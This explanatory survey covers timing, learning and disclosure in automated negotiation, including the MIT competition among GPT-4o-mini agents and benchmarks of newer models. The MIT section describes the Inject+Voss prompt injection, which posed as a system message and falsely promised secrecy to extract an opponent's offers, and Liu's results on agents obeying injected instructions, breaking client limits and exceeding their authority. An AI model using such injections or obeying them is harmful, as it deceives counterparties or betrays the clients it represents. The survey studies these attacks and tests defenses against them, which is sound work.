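The formula assumes that both sides lose value from delay at the same rate. If party 1 loses value at rate r1 and party 2 at rate r2, party 1's share tends to r2D2 / (r1D1 + r2D2). A party that answers nine times as fast but loses value nine times as fast gets only half. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999), a textbook on these models, treats the rate at which each side discounts the future as one source of bargaining power, alongside the risk that talks break down and each side's outside options. The risk of a breakdown can take the place of r in the formula. If the talks have a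 0.1% chance of collapsing each second, waiting considerably reduces what each side can expect to gain, even if the bicycle keeps its value.

If delay carries no penalty, as in the 2024 league, r is zero, the expression in step 3 becomes 0/0, and the advantage disappears.

The result is more doubtful when delay costs very little. Because r cancels out, the formula gives the fast party 90% however small the cost of delay is, as long as there is one. Suppose the surplus in the bicycle sale shrinks by 10% a day. A nine-second wait then costs the two parties a total of about a thirtieth of a cent. The formula gives the buyer only 3 out of 30, but the buyer can refuse that at almost no cost, and two parties who quote prices in whole cents would probably ignore so small a loss. The result is more believable when delay costs more. In the 2011 contest's laptop scenario, each second took away about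 0.5% of a deal's value, so a nine-second reply cost about 4%.

A fast reply can also be a worse one. In a 2002 model by Larson and Sandholm, agents work out their plans while they negotiate, and a deadline stops them from finding the best plan. Each agent's strategy covers both how long to compute and what to offer. An agent that answers in one second might gain bargaining power but lose more by misjudging what the deal is worth.

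### Deadlines measured in seconds

Speed also matters near a deadline, even if waiting carried no penalty before then. In the 2011 contest, Baarslag and colleagues gave each pair of agents a shared three minutes instead of a fixed number of rounds. The agents knew when time would run out but not how long an opponent would take to compute its next offer, so they could not tell how many rounds were left. Computing time usually varied with the number of possible deals.

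An agent can estimate its opponent's speed from earlier rounds and use the estimate to time its last offer. Suppose a seller can accept an offer in half a second but needs two seconds to prepare a counteroffer, and the buyer also needs half a second to accept. A counteroffer is useful to the seller only if at least 2.5 seconds remain. If the buyer sends its last offer 1.5 seconds before the deadline, the seller can accept it but can't counter in time. The offer is then take-it-or-leave-it, and the buyer has the last mover's advantage that Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) describe.

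The tactic depends on the seller needing less time to accept than to counter. If the seller's program spends two seconds on every offer, whether it accepts or counters, an offer with 1.5 seconds left produces no deal and both sides get nothing. Variable reply times also make the tactic riskier. In the example, the buyer has a two-second window in which to make the offer, and a slow network connection could use up much of it.

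The seller can defend itself by deciding its final price before the last few seconds. It can then send a counteroffer almost at once, which shrinks the window. It can also try to make the last offer itself, but that brings back the danger that both sides wait too long.

The 2010 contest instead gave each agent its own three-minute clock, as in chess. Agents had to track their opponent's remaining time as well as their own, because an opponent that ran out might leave unexpectedly. Separate clocks make it harder to trap the other side by waiting, because a party that stalls uses up its own time.

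### When the first proposal wins

In a market with several sellers, a fast one may get the sale before the others have made an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Language-model agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and other agents represented the businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced proposals and paid for one. Its instructions were to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

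The agents overwhelmingly paid for the first proposal they received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's announcement of the study, lists how often each model chose proposals according to their order of arrival:

| Customer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
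| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. In the table, three models chose the first proposal 12 to 14 times as often as the third, which fits the lower part of that range. The other two never chose the third, so their ratio is undefined. GPT-4.1 fell below the range when it hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

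These ratios are imprecise. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If so, a single different purchase would have cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio from 14:1 to 6.5:1.

The numbers also don't fully support the phrase "over quality". The ratio compares how often agents chose early and late proposals. It does not measure how much cheaper or better a late proposal would have to be to win. Nor does it measure how much extra a fast business could charge before the agent chose another, which a business would need to know to exploit these agents.

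The agents appear to have stopped looking too early, rather than comparing all the proposals and preferring the first. In a separate test, the researchers varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The first proposal had an advantage only when proposals arrived one after another and the agent could pay before seeing the rest.

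How much early acceptance hurts customers depends on how good the first proposals are. When agents started with the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers, so stopping early can't have hurt them much. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with more businesses to contact, the first proposals were more likely to be poor, and the agents accepted them anyway. They also mention the extra text the agents had to process, so early acceptance may explain only part of the drop.

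The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the arrival test on newer ones. The closest retest, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), concerns the order of a list. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, showing each set in two orders. Five small models chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, though some still leaned towards one position, and GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price. The models saw all the hotels at once, so the results support the idea that capable models can compare options when they have them, but do not show whether those models would wait for a second proposal.

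*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that some newer shopping agents still have a strong bias towards options that appear early. It also measured the effect of marketing messages on AI shoppers by calculating how large a price premium each message could offset. The same method could show how many dollars a business gains by replying first, a question the Microsoft study left open.

Being first can also help in a two-party negotiation, for a different reason. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that when language-model sellers opened with a higher price, the final price was generally higher too. When the buyer opened instead, the average price was lower. The opening price seems to have acted as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it. A quick agent could benefit by naming a price before the other side does, but it would not need to reply quickly after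 that.

### Replying after a fixed delay

The simplest way to hide response times is to make them all the same. The agent works out its answer and sends it a set time after the offer arrives. Konovalov and Krajbich used this method in the hidden version of their game, where sellers learned every decision at the end of an 11-second period. Fewer than 2% of decisions ran over the limit. The sellers' second prices had no relation to how long the buyers had taken.

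A fixed delay has to be longer than almost any answer the agent will need to compute. If an agent usually replies after exactly 10 seconds but takes 14 over a difficult offer, the longer pause reveals that the offer was difficult. This is a problem for language models because the length of their reasoning can vary greatly. The designer can choose a long delay or cap the time the model spends reasoning. Adding a random pause to the natural response time is less effective, because a counterparty that sees many replies can average out the randomness. A fixed delay also hides only response times, so offers and messages can still reveal the agent's limit.

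Waiting is usually a better way to disguise response times than hurrying, since it does not force the agent to decide with less thought. But the agent's owner can lose a lot by it when delay is harmful. Suppose two agents can each make a counteroffer in 1 second and would split the surplus evenly. If one of them starts waiting until 9 seconds have passed, the alternating-offers formula cuts its share from 50% to 10%. That loss is far more than most counterparties could hope to gain by timing the agent's replies. If delay does almost no harm, as in most private sales, the owner gives up very little.

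A perfectly regular delay also helps a counterparty that wants to make the last offer, because the counterparty can tell exactly when the agent will no longer have time to answer. The agent can avoid this by sending its last replies immediately, whatever the offer. It should decide in advance when to start doing so, so that the change in speed doesn't depend on the offers it has received.

In a market like Microsoft's, even a short delay could lose a selling agent the sale. A buying agent can protect its owner by collecting proposals for a set time, say 30 seconds, and shuffling them before comparing them. Sellers would then gain no advantage by replying in one second instead of 20. The customer would wait a little longer, and a proposal might expire in the meantime. Since the models in Microsoft's test rarely waited when waiting was optional, the designer would do better to build the delay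 into the software that passes proposals to the model.

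## Prices set against a buyer whose learning rule is known

The 2024 tournament agents kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, but many commercial programs deal with the same counterparty thousands of times and adjust as they go. A seller can therefore use today's prices to change what the buyer's program does tomorrow. Researchers have mostly studied this in repeated take-it-or-leave-it pricing, a very simple form of bargaining. In each round the seller sets a price for one item, and the buyer accepts or rejects it without making a counteroffer.

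A buyer that sees the price and knows what the item is worth can buy whenever the price is low enough. Learning matters more when the buyer has to commit before seeing the price. An advertiser's bidding program, for example, submits a bid for an ad slot and finds out afterwards whether it won and what it paid. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points out that search engines don't generally publish how they set their minimum prices. Even the only bidder for a keyword may therefore face a seller that adjusts the minimum based on its past bids.

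### Regret

Researchers usually judge a learning program by its regret. This is its shortfall against the best single action, repeated in every round against the same prices:

regret = total payoff of the best fixed action − the learner's actual total payoff

A program has "no regret" if its shortfall per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does. Multiplicative weights, a standard method, keeps a running total of what each action has earned or would have earned, and picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with that action's total. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) illustrates the method with a version in which an action's weight doubles every time it pays 1.

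Braverman and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it almost never picks an action whose average payoff so far is clearly lower than the best action's. Multiplicative weights and several other common methods are mean-based.

The weakness of regret is that it compares the buyer's strategies against the same prices, even though a seller who knows how the buyer learns can choose prices for their effect on the buyer.

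### Free, then overpriced

Suppose an item is worth 1 to the buyer in every round, and the buyer's program either commits to buying or stays out. The price is 0 for 500 rounds and then 1.9 for another 500. After the free rounds, buying has a running total of 500 and staying out has 0. Each overpriced round takes 0.9 off the total for buying, but that total is still 50 at the end, so the program never stops buying.

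The items were worth 1,000 to the buyer, who kept 50 of that value while the seller got the other 950. Yet the buyer has no regret, because always buying would have earned the same 50 and never buying would have earned nothing. Stopping after round 500 would have earned 500, but regret is measured only against taking the same action in every round.

The seller gained nothing from this scheme, since a constant price of 0.95 would also have earned 950. More generally, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that if a no-regret learner has only two actions, the other side can't do better in the long run than by committing to one fixed strategy. The seller can profit from changing the price only in more complicated situations, such as when the item's value varies and only the buyer knows it.

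### When the value is private and varies

Braverman and colleagues work through such a case. In each round the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer with probability one half, 0.50 with probability one quarter and 1 with probability one quarter. The seller knows these probabilities but not the current value. The buyer's program keeps separate running totals for each value, so it learns separately what to do at each one.

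Over 1,200 rounds, a constant price can earn at most 300. This is the monopoly revenue, the most a seller can expect from a fixed price. Now suppose the item is free for 600 rounds and costs 1 for the other 600:

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by buying and continues to the end.
- When it is worth 0.50, the buyer gains 0.50 in each free round and loses 0.50 in each later one. The total only reaches zero in the last round, so the buyer again continues to the end.
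- When it is worth 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 in each free round and loses 0.75 in each later one. The total runs out at round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller sells 200 items at a price of 1 between rounds 600 and 800, and about another 200 after that:

| Price | Items sold | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 throughout | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.50 throughout | 600 | 300 | 150 |
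| 1 throughout | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 0 for 600 rounds, then 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 150 |

The seller earns a third more than it would with any fixed price. Whether the buyer is worse off depends on which fixed price the seller would have chosen instead, because the free rounds also lead to sales that would not have happened at a price of 0.50 or 1.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options can earn as close as it likes to the item's full average value, 600 in this example, against any mean-based learner. The scheme offers several possible bids, each with a free period followed by an overpriced one. The seller times these periods so that the buyer purchases in every round, whatever the item is worth, and ends with almost no net gain. The seller can fix the whole scheme in advance without knowing the odds of each value. It needs to know that the learner is mean-based, but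 not the learner's exact formula.

The scheme relies on the buyer sometimes bidding more than the item is worth. Braverman and colleagues show that an agent with a firm limit, which never does that, can still overpay. In their second example, the buyer can bid 0.25 or 0.50 and pays what it bids. A bid of 0.50 always wins, while a bid of 0.25 wins nothing for the first 400 rounds and always wins after that. When the item is worth 1, the lower bid then gains 0.75 a round instead of 0.50. But its running total only catches up in the final round, so the buyer pays 0.50 to the end. The seller earns 350 over the 1,200 rounds, which is more than the monopoly revenue, even though the buyer never makes a loss.

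### Learning rules that resist

Braverman and colleagues also built a no-regret learner against which a seller cannot earn more in the long run than by charging the monopoly price every round. The learner compares its earnings with what it would have earned from each fixed bid, and from bidding as it would if the item were worth less. In the free-then-1 example, the buyer stops buying at round 800 when the item is worth 0.25. Doing the same would also have earned it more when the item is worth 0.50, so the improved learner soon stops in that case too. The seller's revenue falls from 400 to about 300.

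The proof treats a buyer that would not have gained by acting as if its value were lower like an auction bidder with no reason to understate its value. The seller therefore can't earn more than it would in an auction with honest bidders, which with one buyer is the monopoly revenue.

Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, found that even multiplicative weights can resist exploitation if the buyer applies it to a different choice. Instead of learning a separate bid for each value, the buyer learns what share of its possible values, counting down from the highest, should get the high bid. The program then credits the high bid only with the gain on the least valuable item it is currently buying. In the free rounds that gain is 0.25, however much the other items are worth. The credit runs out after 200 overpriced rounds, and the buyer soon limits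 itself to items worth 1. Revenue is again about 300.

Zhao's result covers any no-regret method used in this way, even if the seller changes the auction format every round. It requires that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing. Most auctions in use meet both conditions. If there are several bidders, the result requires all of them to learn this way.

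### Swap regret

Auctions have a helpful structure that other dealings lack, so for games in general Deng and colleagues use a stricter measure called swap regret. For each action, one calculates how much more the learner would have earned by switching to the best single alternative in every round where it chose that action. The learner's swap regret is the sum of these amounts over all its actions.

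Their example gives the learner three actions, Left, Middle and Right, while the counterparty chooses between Top and Bottom. Each cell below shows the counterparty's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.01 standing for a small bonus:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A counterparty that commits to a fixed strategy, including a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, can average at most 0, its Stackelberg value. Playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 earns far more. During the first half, Left's total rises to 5 while Middle's falls to −500. Once the counterparty switches, Left loses its lead within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is 0. Middle would now gain the learner 1 a round, but its total needs the whole second half to recover from −500. The learner therefore stays with Right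 for 495 rounds, and the counterparty earns 2 in each, for a total of 990.

The learner ends with 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 495, because Middle would have earned it 1 in every round where it chose Right.

A learner without swap regret avoids this trap. As Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle immediately looks better. It then switches to Middle, and the counterparty loses 2 a round.

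Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the counterparty's average gain can't exceed the Stackelberg value in any game of this kind. The rounds can be grouped by the learner's action. Within each group, the counterparty played Top and Bottom in some proportion, and the learner's action was nearly the best reply to that proportion, because otherwise the learner would have swap regret. The counterparty could have got the same result by committing to that proportion from the start, so its average gain in that group was no more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit therefore applies to its average gain over all rounds.

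The cap limits what the counterparty earns overall but does not prevent every bad purchase. In the example with prices of 0 and 1.9, the buyer bought in every round and would have earned less by never buying, so it had no swap regret either. It overpaid 500 times, but the seller still earned less than the total of about 1,000 it could have earned by charging a constant price just below 1.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that whenever a learner can be made to incur swap regret, there is some game in which a counterparty gains at least half that amount above its Stackelberg value. The game may be artificial, with many actions for the counterparty, so the result doesn't mean that the learner is at risk in an ordinary market.

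### What the cap leaves open

The cap can take a very large number of rounds to apply. Under Hartline's upper bounds for standard methods, a learner with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 may need about 92,000 rounds to bring ordinary regret down to 0.01 a round, and about 921,000 to do the same for swap regret. These are worst-case figures, and a learner may do much better in practice.

A little remaining swap regret can also benefit the counterparty a lot. In another of Hartline's examples, the learner gains only a tiny amount by choosing the right action, while the wrong action gives the counterparty 1. If that amount is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 a round can let the counterparty earn 0.5 a round more than its Stackelberg value.

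Bargaining needs an even stronger guarantee, because the parties have private information and move in turn. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define a version of swap regret for such games, called profile swap regret. They prove that a learner resists manipulation exactly when it has no profile swap regret in the long run, and they give an efficient method for achieving this. However, calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of its play is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. An owner could therefore install a resistant learner, but might struggle to check from the logs whether a supplier's program is one.

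Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing programs all operate in one online marketplace. Even if none of the programs has swap regret, the marketplace's owner can sometimes profit by manipulating them together. The researchers designed learners that jointly prevent this, but each has to calculate a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, no fast method can prevent the manipulation in general. All the sellers would also have to adopt the scheme, even though they compete with one another.

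*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which an agent facing another learner earns less with a no-swap-regret rule, which resists exploitation, than with an ordinary no-regret rule.

### Whether the seller can work out what to do

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a nearly optimal plan for exploiting a learner that uses multiplicative weights in general games, even if the counterparty knows the rule exactly. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this result in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* to mean-based learners generally and to counterparties that randomise.

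These proofs do little to protect a buyer, because they concern the hardest games and nearly optimal plans, while a seller needs only a profitable plan for one market. A seller can give the item away and then charge 1 without any calculation, and could even find such a sequence of prices by trial and error.

Learners are safer in zero-sum games such as poker. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains that the counterparty's total advantage in these games can't exceed the learner's regret. With a well-chosen learning rate, this advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it becomes negligible per round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that random errors in the learner's running totals don't remove this small advantage. Pricing, like other bargaining, is not zero-sum, and the seller's advantage can grow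 in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Which agents are exposed

Online advertising fits the theory best because bidding programs enter very many auctions and commit to bids before they know the price. Braverman and colleagues chose their model partly because an earlier study by Nekipelov and colleagues had found that most bidders' behavior on Microsoft's Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. But resistant learners also have no regret, so a seller can't tell from that finding whether a bidder is mean-based. An agent that sells one bicycle, or renews a supply contract once a year, has far too few rounds for the theory to matter.

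The seller must also be able to afford the free period. The model assumes items cost nothing to supply, which is nearly true of ad slots but not of goods. In the 1,200-round example, the seller supplies 1,000 items to earn 400, while a constant price of 1 earns 300 from only 300 items. The constant price is more profitable if each item costs the seller more than about 0.14. The buyer might also replace its software or leave when the free period ends, after the seller has given away 600 items. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note, of research on repeated contracts, that not knowing how long the relationship will last can also reduce the advantage.

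A rival seller makes the scheme much less profitable. In the earlier example, the item is always worth 1 and the seller charges 0 for 500 rounds, then 1.9. Suppose a second seller always charges 0.50 and the buyer tracks both prices. After 500 rounds, the buyer's total gain is 500 at the first seller's prices and 250 at the rival's. The gap then closes by 1.4 a round, so the buyer switches after about 179 overpriced rounds. The first seller earns about 340 instead of 950, which is less than the 490 it could have earned by charging 0.49 throughout.

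The theorems concern learners defined by a formula, and a language-model agent may not behave like one. It might read a log of past purchases and notice that the price has jumped, or it might make the same mistake as a mean-based learner and conclude that the supplier has been good value overall. An experimenter could test this by running the two-phase schedule and having a model choose, before it sees each price, whether to commit to the supplier.

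The simplest protection is for the buyer to see the price before committing. If the buyer in the 1,200-round example bought only when the posted price was no higher than the item's value, the free-then-1 schedule would earn the seller 150. No other schedule could earn more than 300 on average, because each round would be a separate sale at a posted price.

That rule works because the item's value is drawn afresh each time. If the value never changes, a seller can learn the buyer's limit by raising the price until the buyer refuses, then charge slightly less from then on. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) describes a known result for this case. If the buyer is fully strategic and considers how each answer will affect later prices, even a seller who commits in advance to a rule for adjusting prices can expect to earn no more than it would from a constant price.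 Such a buyer must sometimes refuse a price within its limit, which an agent that only compares each price with its limit will never do.

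## Getting an agent to disclose its position: the MIT negotiation competition

An agent that runs on a language model can reveal its limit in one sentence, sometimes just because the counterparty asks, whereas a pricing program reveals its limit gradually through what it buys and refuses. A competition that MIT researchers held online in February 2025 showed how well asking can work. Each entrant wrote a prompt, or plain-English instructions, which the organisers gave to a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Since every agent ran on the same model, differences in their results came mainly from the prompts.

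About 250 people entered a preliminary round on the price of a used table, and 197 submitted agents to the final. In the final, each pair of agents negotiated three scenarios twice, swapping roles the second time. One scenario was the sale of a used chair. The other two, a rental contract and an employment contract, had several terms to settle, so an agent could concede a term that mattered little to it in return for a better deal on another. The final produced about 116,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives a total of over 180,000, including the preliminary round.

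The organisers scored agents on four criteria:

- Value claimed was what the agent gained for itself. For the chair, this was the difference between the price and the agent's best alternative, and a failed negotiation scored zero. For the contracts, it was the number of points the agent earned, up to 3,500, with 500 for no deal.
- Value created was the two sides' points added together. It applied only to the contracts.
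- Subjective value was the opposing agent's rating of the encounter, including how fair it was and how satisfied the opponent felt.
- Efficiency was the number of messages the agents needed to reach a deal.

In the chair scenario, the seller could sell the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one from a shop for $120, which left a surplus of $80 to split. Agents reached a deal 68% of the time and gained about $28 on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. The best agent averaged $49 and the worst $10.

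### How Inject+Voss worked

Inject+Voss was one of the most successful agents at claiming value. Taivo Pungas, an executive at the negotiation software company Pactum, wrote it. The "Inject" part was a prompt injection, a message that looked like a routine system instruction and asked the opponent to list the offers it was prepared to make, down to its final one. The message falsely promised that the sender would not see the answer.

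The "Voss" part came from Chris Voss, who writes about negotiation. Whenever the opponent offered less than it had shown it could accept, Inject+Voss replied with a stock question that left the opponent to find a better offer, and so avoided having to justify a price of its own.

The organisers published an example in which Inject+Voss was selling the chair. The buyer offered $100, received the request, and listed offers of $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120. At that price the buyer did no better than it would have at the shop, so the seller took the entire surplus.

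Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, while language models are designed to follow instructions. The competition's software may have made this worse. Pungas reports in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that the software passed the opponent's messages to the model in the format normally used for a user's requests. Pungas also found that agents tended to honour the offers they had listed, so an opponent that disclosed its final offer would usually stand by it.

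Pungas's account is first-hand, but its conclusion that firms should not rely on a language model alone suits a company that sells an alternative. It reports failures as well as successes. Agents did not believe false claims that they had already offered a better price, and attempts to trigger their safety training failed. Pungas did better with the simpler trick of pretending to have lost the opponent's offers and asking for a reminder. The answer was often close to the opponent's limit.

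### What the agents gave away unasked

The organisers began every agent's instructions by telling the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice. This made the prompts easier to compare, but it also meant that the model was supposed to disregard whatever it knew about keeping a limit secret. Unless the entrant forbade disclosure, little discouraged the agent from revealing its limit. A firm that used the same model without that instruction might have seen fewer disclosures.

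Many agents disclosed their positions without being tricked. The organisers published six sample negotiations over the chair, and in all six the buyer mentioned the shop's price of $120 in its first message. People also cite a rival's price to argue for a discount, but here $120 was the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. Two of the six sellers revealed that the shop would pay them only $40. The samples are too few to show how common such disclosures were.

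The buyer that faced Inject+Voss had therefore revealed its limit before the injection arrived. The injection turned a price the buyer had mentioned in passing into an offer that the seller could accept.

Friendly questions could also get an agent to disclose its position. An agent called Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport, ask what the other side wanted and what its alternatives were, and use the answers to get the best possible terms. In one of the samples, it sold the chair with a small cushion for $126 to a buyer that had just mentioned the $120 chair at the shop. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to the buyer, the buyer would have done better at the shop.

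### Did exploitation pay?

The organisers' published results put Inject+Voss second for value claimed, although Pungas reports that it came first. The same results put it in the bottom 12% of agents for how opponents rated the encounter. The overall ranking took both measures into account, so Inject+Voss did not win overall.

The prompt for NegoMate, the winner, told the model to begin with a long analysis of its goals, the value of each term, its walk-away price and what the opponent probably wanted. The model then wrote a plan, including an opening position and a bottom line. The prompt also told it to keep all of this from the opponent.

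In one sample, NegoMate was selling the chair and planned to accept no less than $100, although the shop would have paid only $40. It got $100, which gave it $60 of the $80 surplus. The higher minimum might also have limited the damage from a trick like Pungas's, because an opponent that obtained the plan would have seen a bottom line of $100.

NegoMate earned more points in the two contract scenarios than any other agent. It also ranked second in opponents' ratings and third in value created. An agent could therefore score highly without tricking its opponents.

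MIT Sloan presents the competition as evidence that ruthlessness fails, which is a fair reading of agents such as "The Art of the Deal". Its prompt told it to lie, threaten and keep pushing, and opponents walked away so often that it had trouble claiming value. In one sample, it demanded $140 from a buyer who could pay $120 at the shop, and the buyer left.

The evidence against Inject+Voss is weaker. It was one of the best agents in the competition at claiming value, and failed negotiations lowered that score, so its rank already reflects any deals its tactics lost. It missed the overall title because the organisers also counted opponents' ratings, which someone selling a single chair has little reason to care about.

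A bad rating would matter more if the two sides expected to deal again. A supplier that discovered the trick might refuse to negotiate, demand better terms next time or warn other firms. None of this could happen in the competition because its negotiations were one-off. The ratings may indicate that exploitation would hurt the exploiter in later deals, but the competition did not measure this.

The ratings also came from language models. The organisers compared models' ratings with those that people gave after the same negotiations, in 228 cases from a different study. The correlation was 0.58, so the models' ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in people's. People might judge the deception more harshly than a model did if they noticed it, but they might be satisfied if they never did.

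### What one sentence costs

The competition could not show how much disclosure alone worsens an agent's results, because an agent that reveals its limit may also bargain badly in other ways. Liu isolated the effect of disclosure with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark behind the results on disclosed limits described earlier. It runs the same negotiation with and without a sentence stating the client's limit.

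The counterparty is a program that sets its offers by fixed rules and fills in its messages from templates. Each time the agent refuses or makes a counter-proposal, the program moves its offer a set fraction of the way to its current limit. It becomes more generous if the agent supplies relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or successfully asks for a supervisor. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as an urgent deadline, the program concedes at most half of the surplus. If the agent discloses its own limit, the program makes that limit its final offer.

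Liu wrote 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills, rents and second-hand sales, and paired each with each of seven tactics to make 1,764 scenarios. The program could be cooperative, make a very low opening offer or stonewall. The other four tactics changed only its words. It could ask for private information on a pretext, invent a deadline, cite a made-up rule or insert instructions for the agent's model.

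The disclosing sentence eliminated the surplus of Liu's careful scripted agent and reduced the share of the agent's negotiations that ended in a deal from 82% to 60%. One possible reason is that in 30% of the situations the client set a stricter limit partway through, while the counterparty kept offering the old limit.

Liu repeated the experiment with two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, adding the sentence to the agent's first message so that only the counterparty could see it. To isolate the effect on price, Liu looked at cases in which both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not disclosed its limit on its own. On Liu's scale from 0 to 1, the sentence lowered Gemma's result by 0.30 and Qwen's by 0.32. In the bicycle sale, that would be about 9 of the 30.

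These losses are smaller than the scripted agent's 0.70 mainly because the models would have gained less even without disclosing. An agent that discloses its position to this counterparty loses nearly everything it would otherwise have gained, so a better negotiator loses more. The loss would be smaller against a less disciplined opponent.

Across all negotiations where a deal was possible, the average loss was 0.21 for Gemma and 0.12 for Qwen. The averages are lower partly because the models had already disclosed the limit in up to 42% of the original runs. The sentence also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

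### How newer models respond

GPT-4o-mini is now a poor guide to what the best models do. By February 2026, *PieArena* was already testing negotiators built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Liu's 17 models are more recent, with release dates in 2025 and 2026, and they vary widely:

| Model | Stated the client's limit | Gave requested private information | Obeyed an injected instruction | Average surplus |
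|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 4% | 25% | 0.32 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6% | 5% | 31% | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 14% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 31% | 57% | 0.13 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 56% | 40% | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 2% | 15% | −0.34 |

The first column covers all negotiations, while the next two cover only those in which the counterparty tried the tactic. A low disclosure rate does not always mean a model is careful. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, rarely stated its client's limit but agreed to a loss-making deal in 26% of negotiations.

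As in the MIT samples, the models often disclosed the limit without being asked. They disclosed it only 1 percentage point more often when the counterparty requested private information than when the counterparty was cooperative. Some of those requests were for other facts, such as a Social Security number, so asking directly about the limit may have a larger effect.

Even the model with the highest average surplus made this mistake. In a dispute with an internet provider, Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for a $165 credit and, in the same message, threatened a formal complaint unless the provider agreed to at least $145, which was the client's limit. They settled at exactly $145. The model seems to have used the limit to make its threat sound firm.

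Injected instructions were the most effective of the tactics that changed only the counterparty's words. They raised by 16 percentage points the share of negotiations in which an agent exceeded its authority, broke its client's limit or revealed private information. False deadlines and made-up rules had almost no effect. The counterparty used the injections to request identity details or to tell the agent to accept an offer, but never to request a list of future offers, so Liu's results do not show how often Pungas's trick would work on these models.

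Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and turned off or limited extended reasoning in models that offered it. The strongest current agents may resist much better than the ones Liu tested. The count of disclosures could also be too low, because Liu's software looked for the exact limit and would have missed a paraphrase such as "a little under 150".

Liu tried to solve the problem with better instructions, giving Qwen3.5-9B a checklist with reminders of its duties and a warning not to trust instructions in the counterparty's messages. The share of injected instructions the model followed fell from 57% to 20%, although the first figure may be somewhat high, since two repeat runs gave 46% and 47%. The checklist did much less for confidentiality. The model still revealed private information in 49% of negotiations, compared with 54% before.

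Stricter instructions to treat the other party as an adversary and reveal nothing private reduced that figure to 35%. But the model then reached a deal in 26% of negotiations instead of 59%, and its average surplus fell from 0.13 to 0.04. Liu also tried a program that checked the agent's binding actions, such as accepting an offer. It stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals but did not reduce disclosure, because it did not check the agent's messages.

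## Whether language-model opponents use what they know

Liu's scripted counterparty exploits any limit it learns, but a language model in the same position may bargain differently. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told only one side the other's limit, and the side that had to guess usually got the better price.

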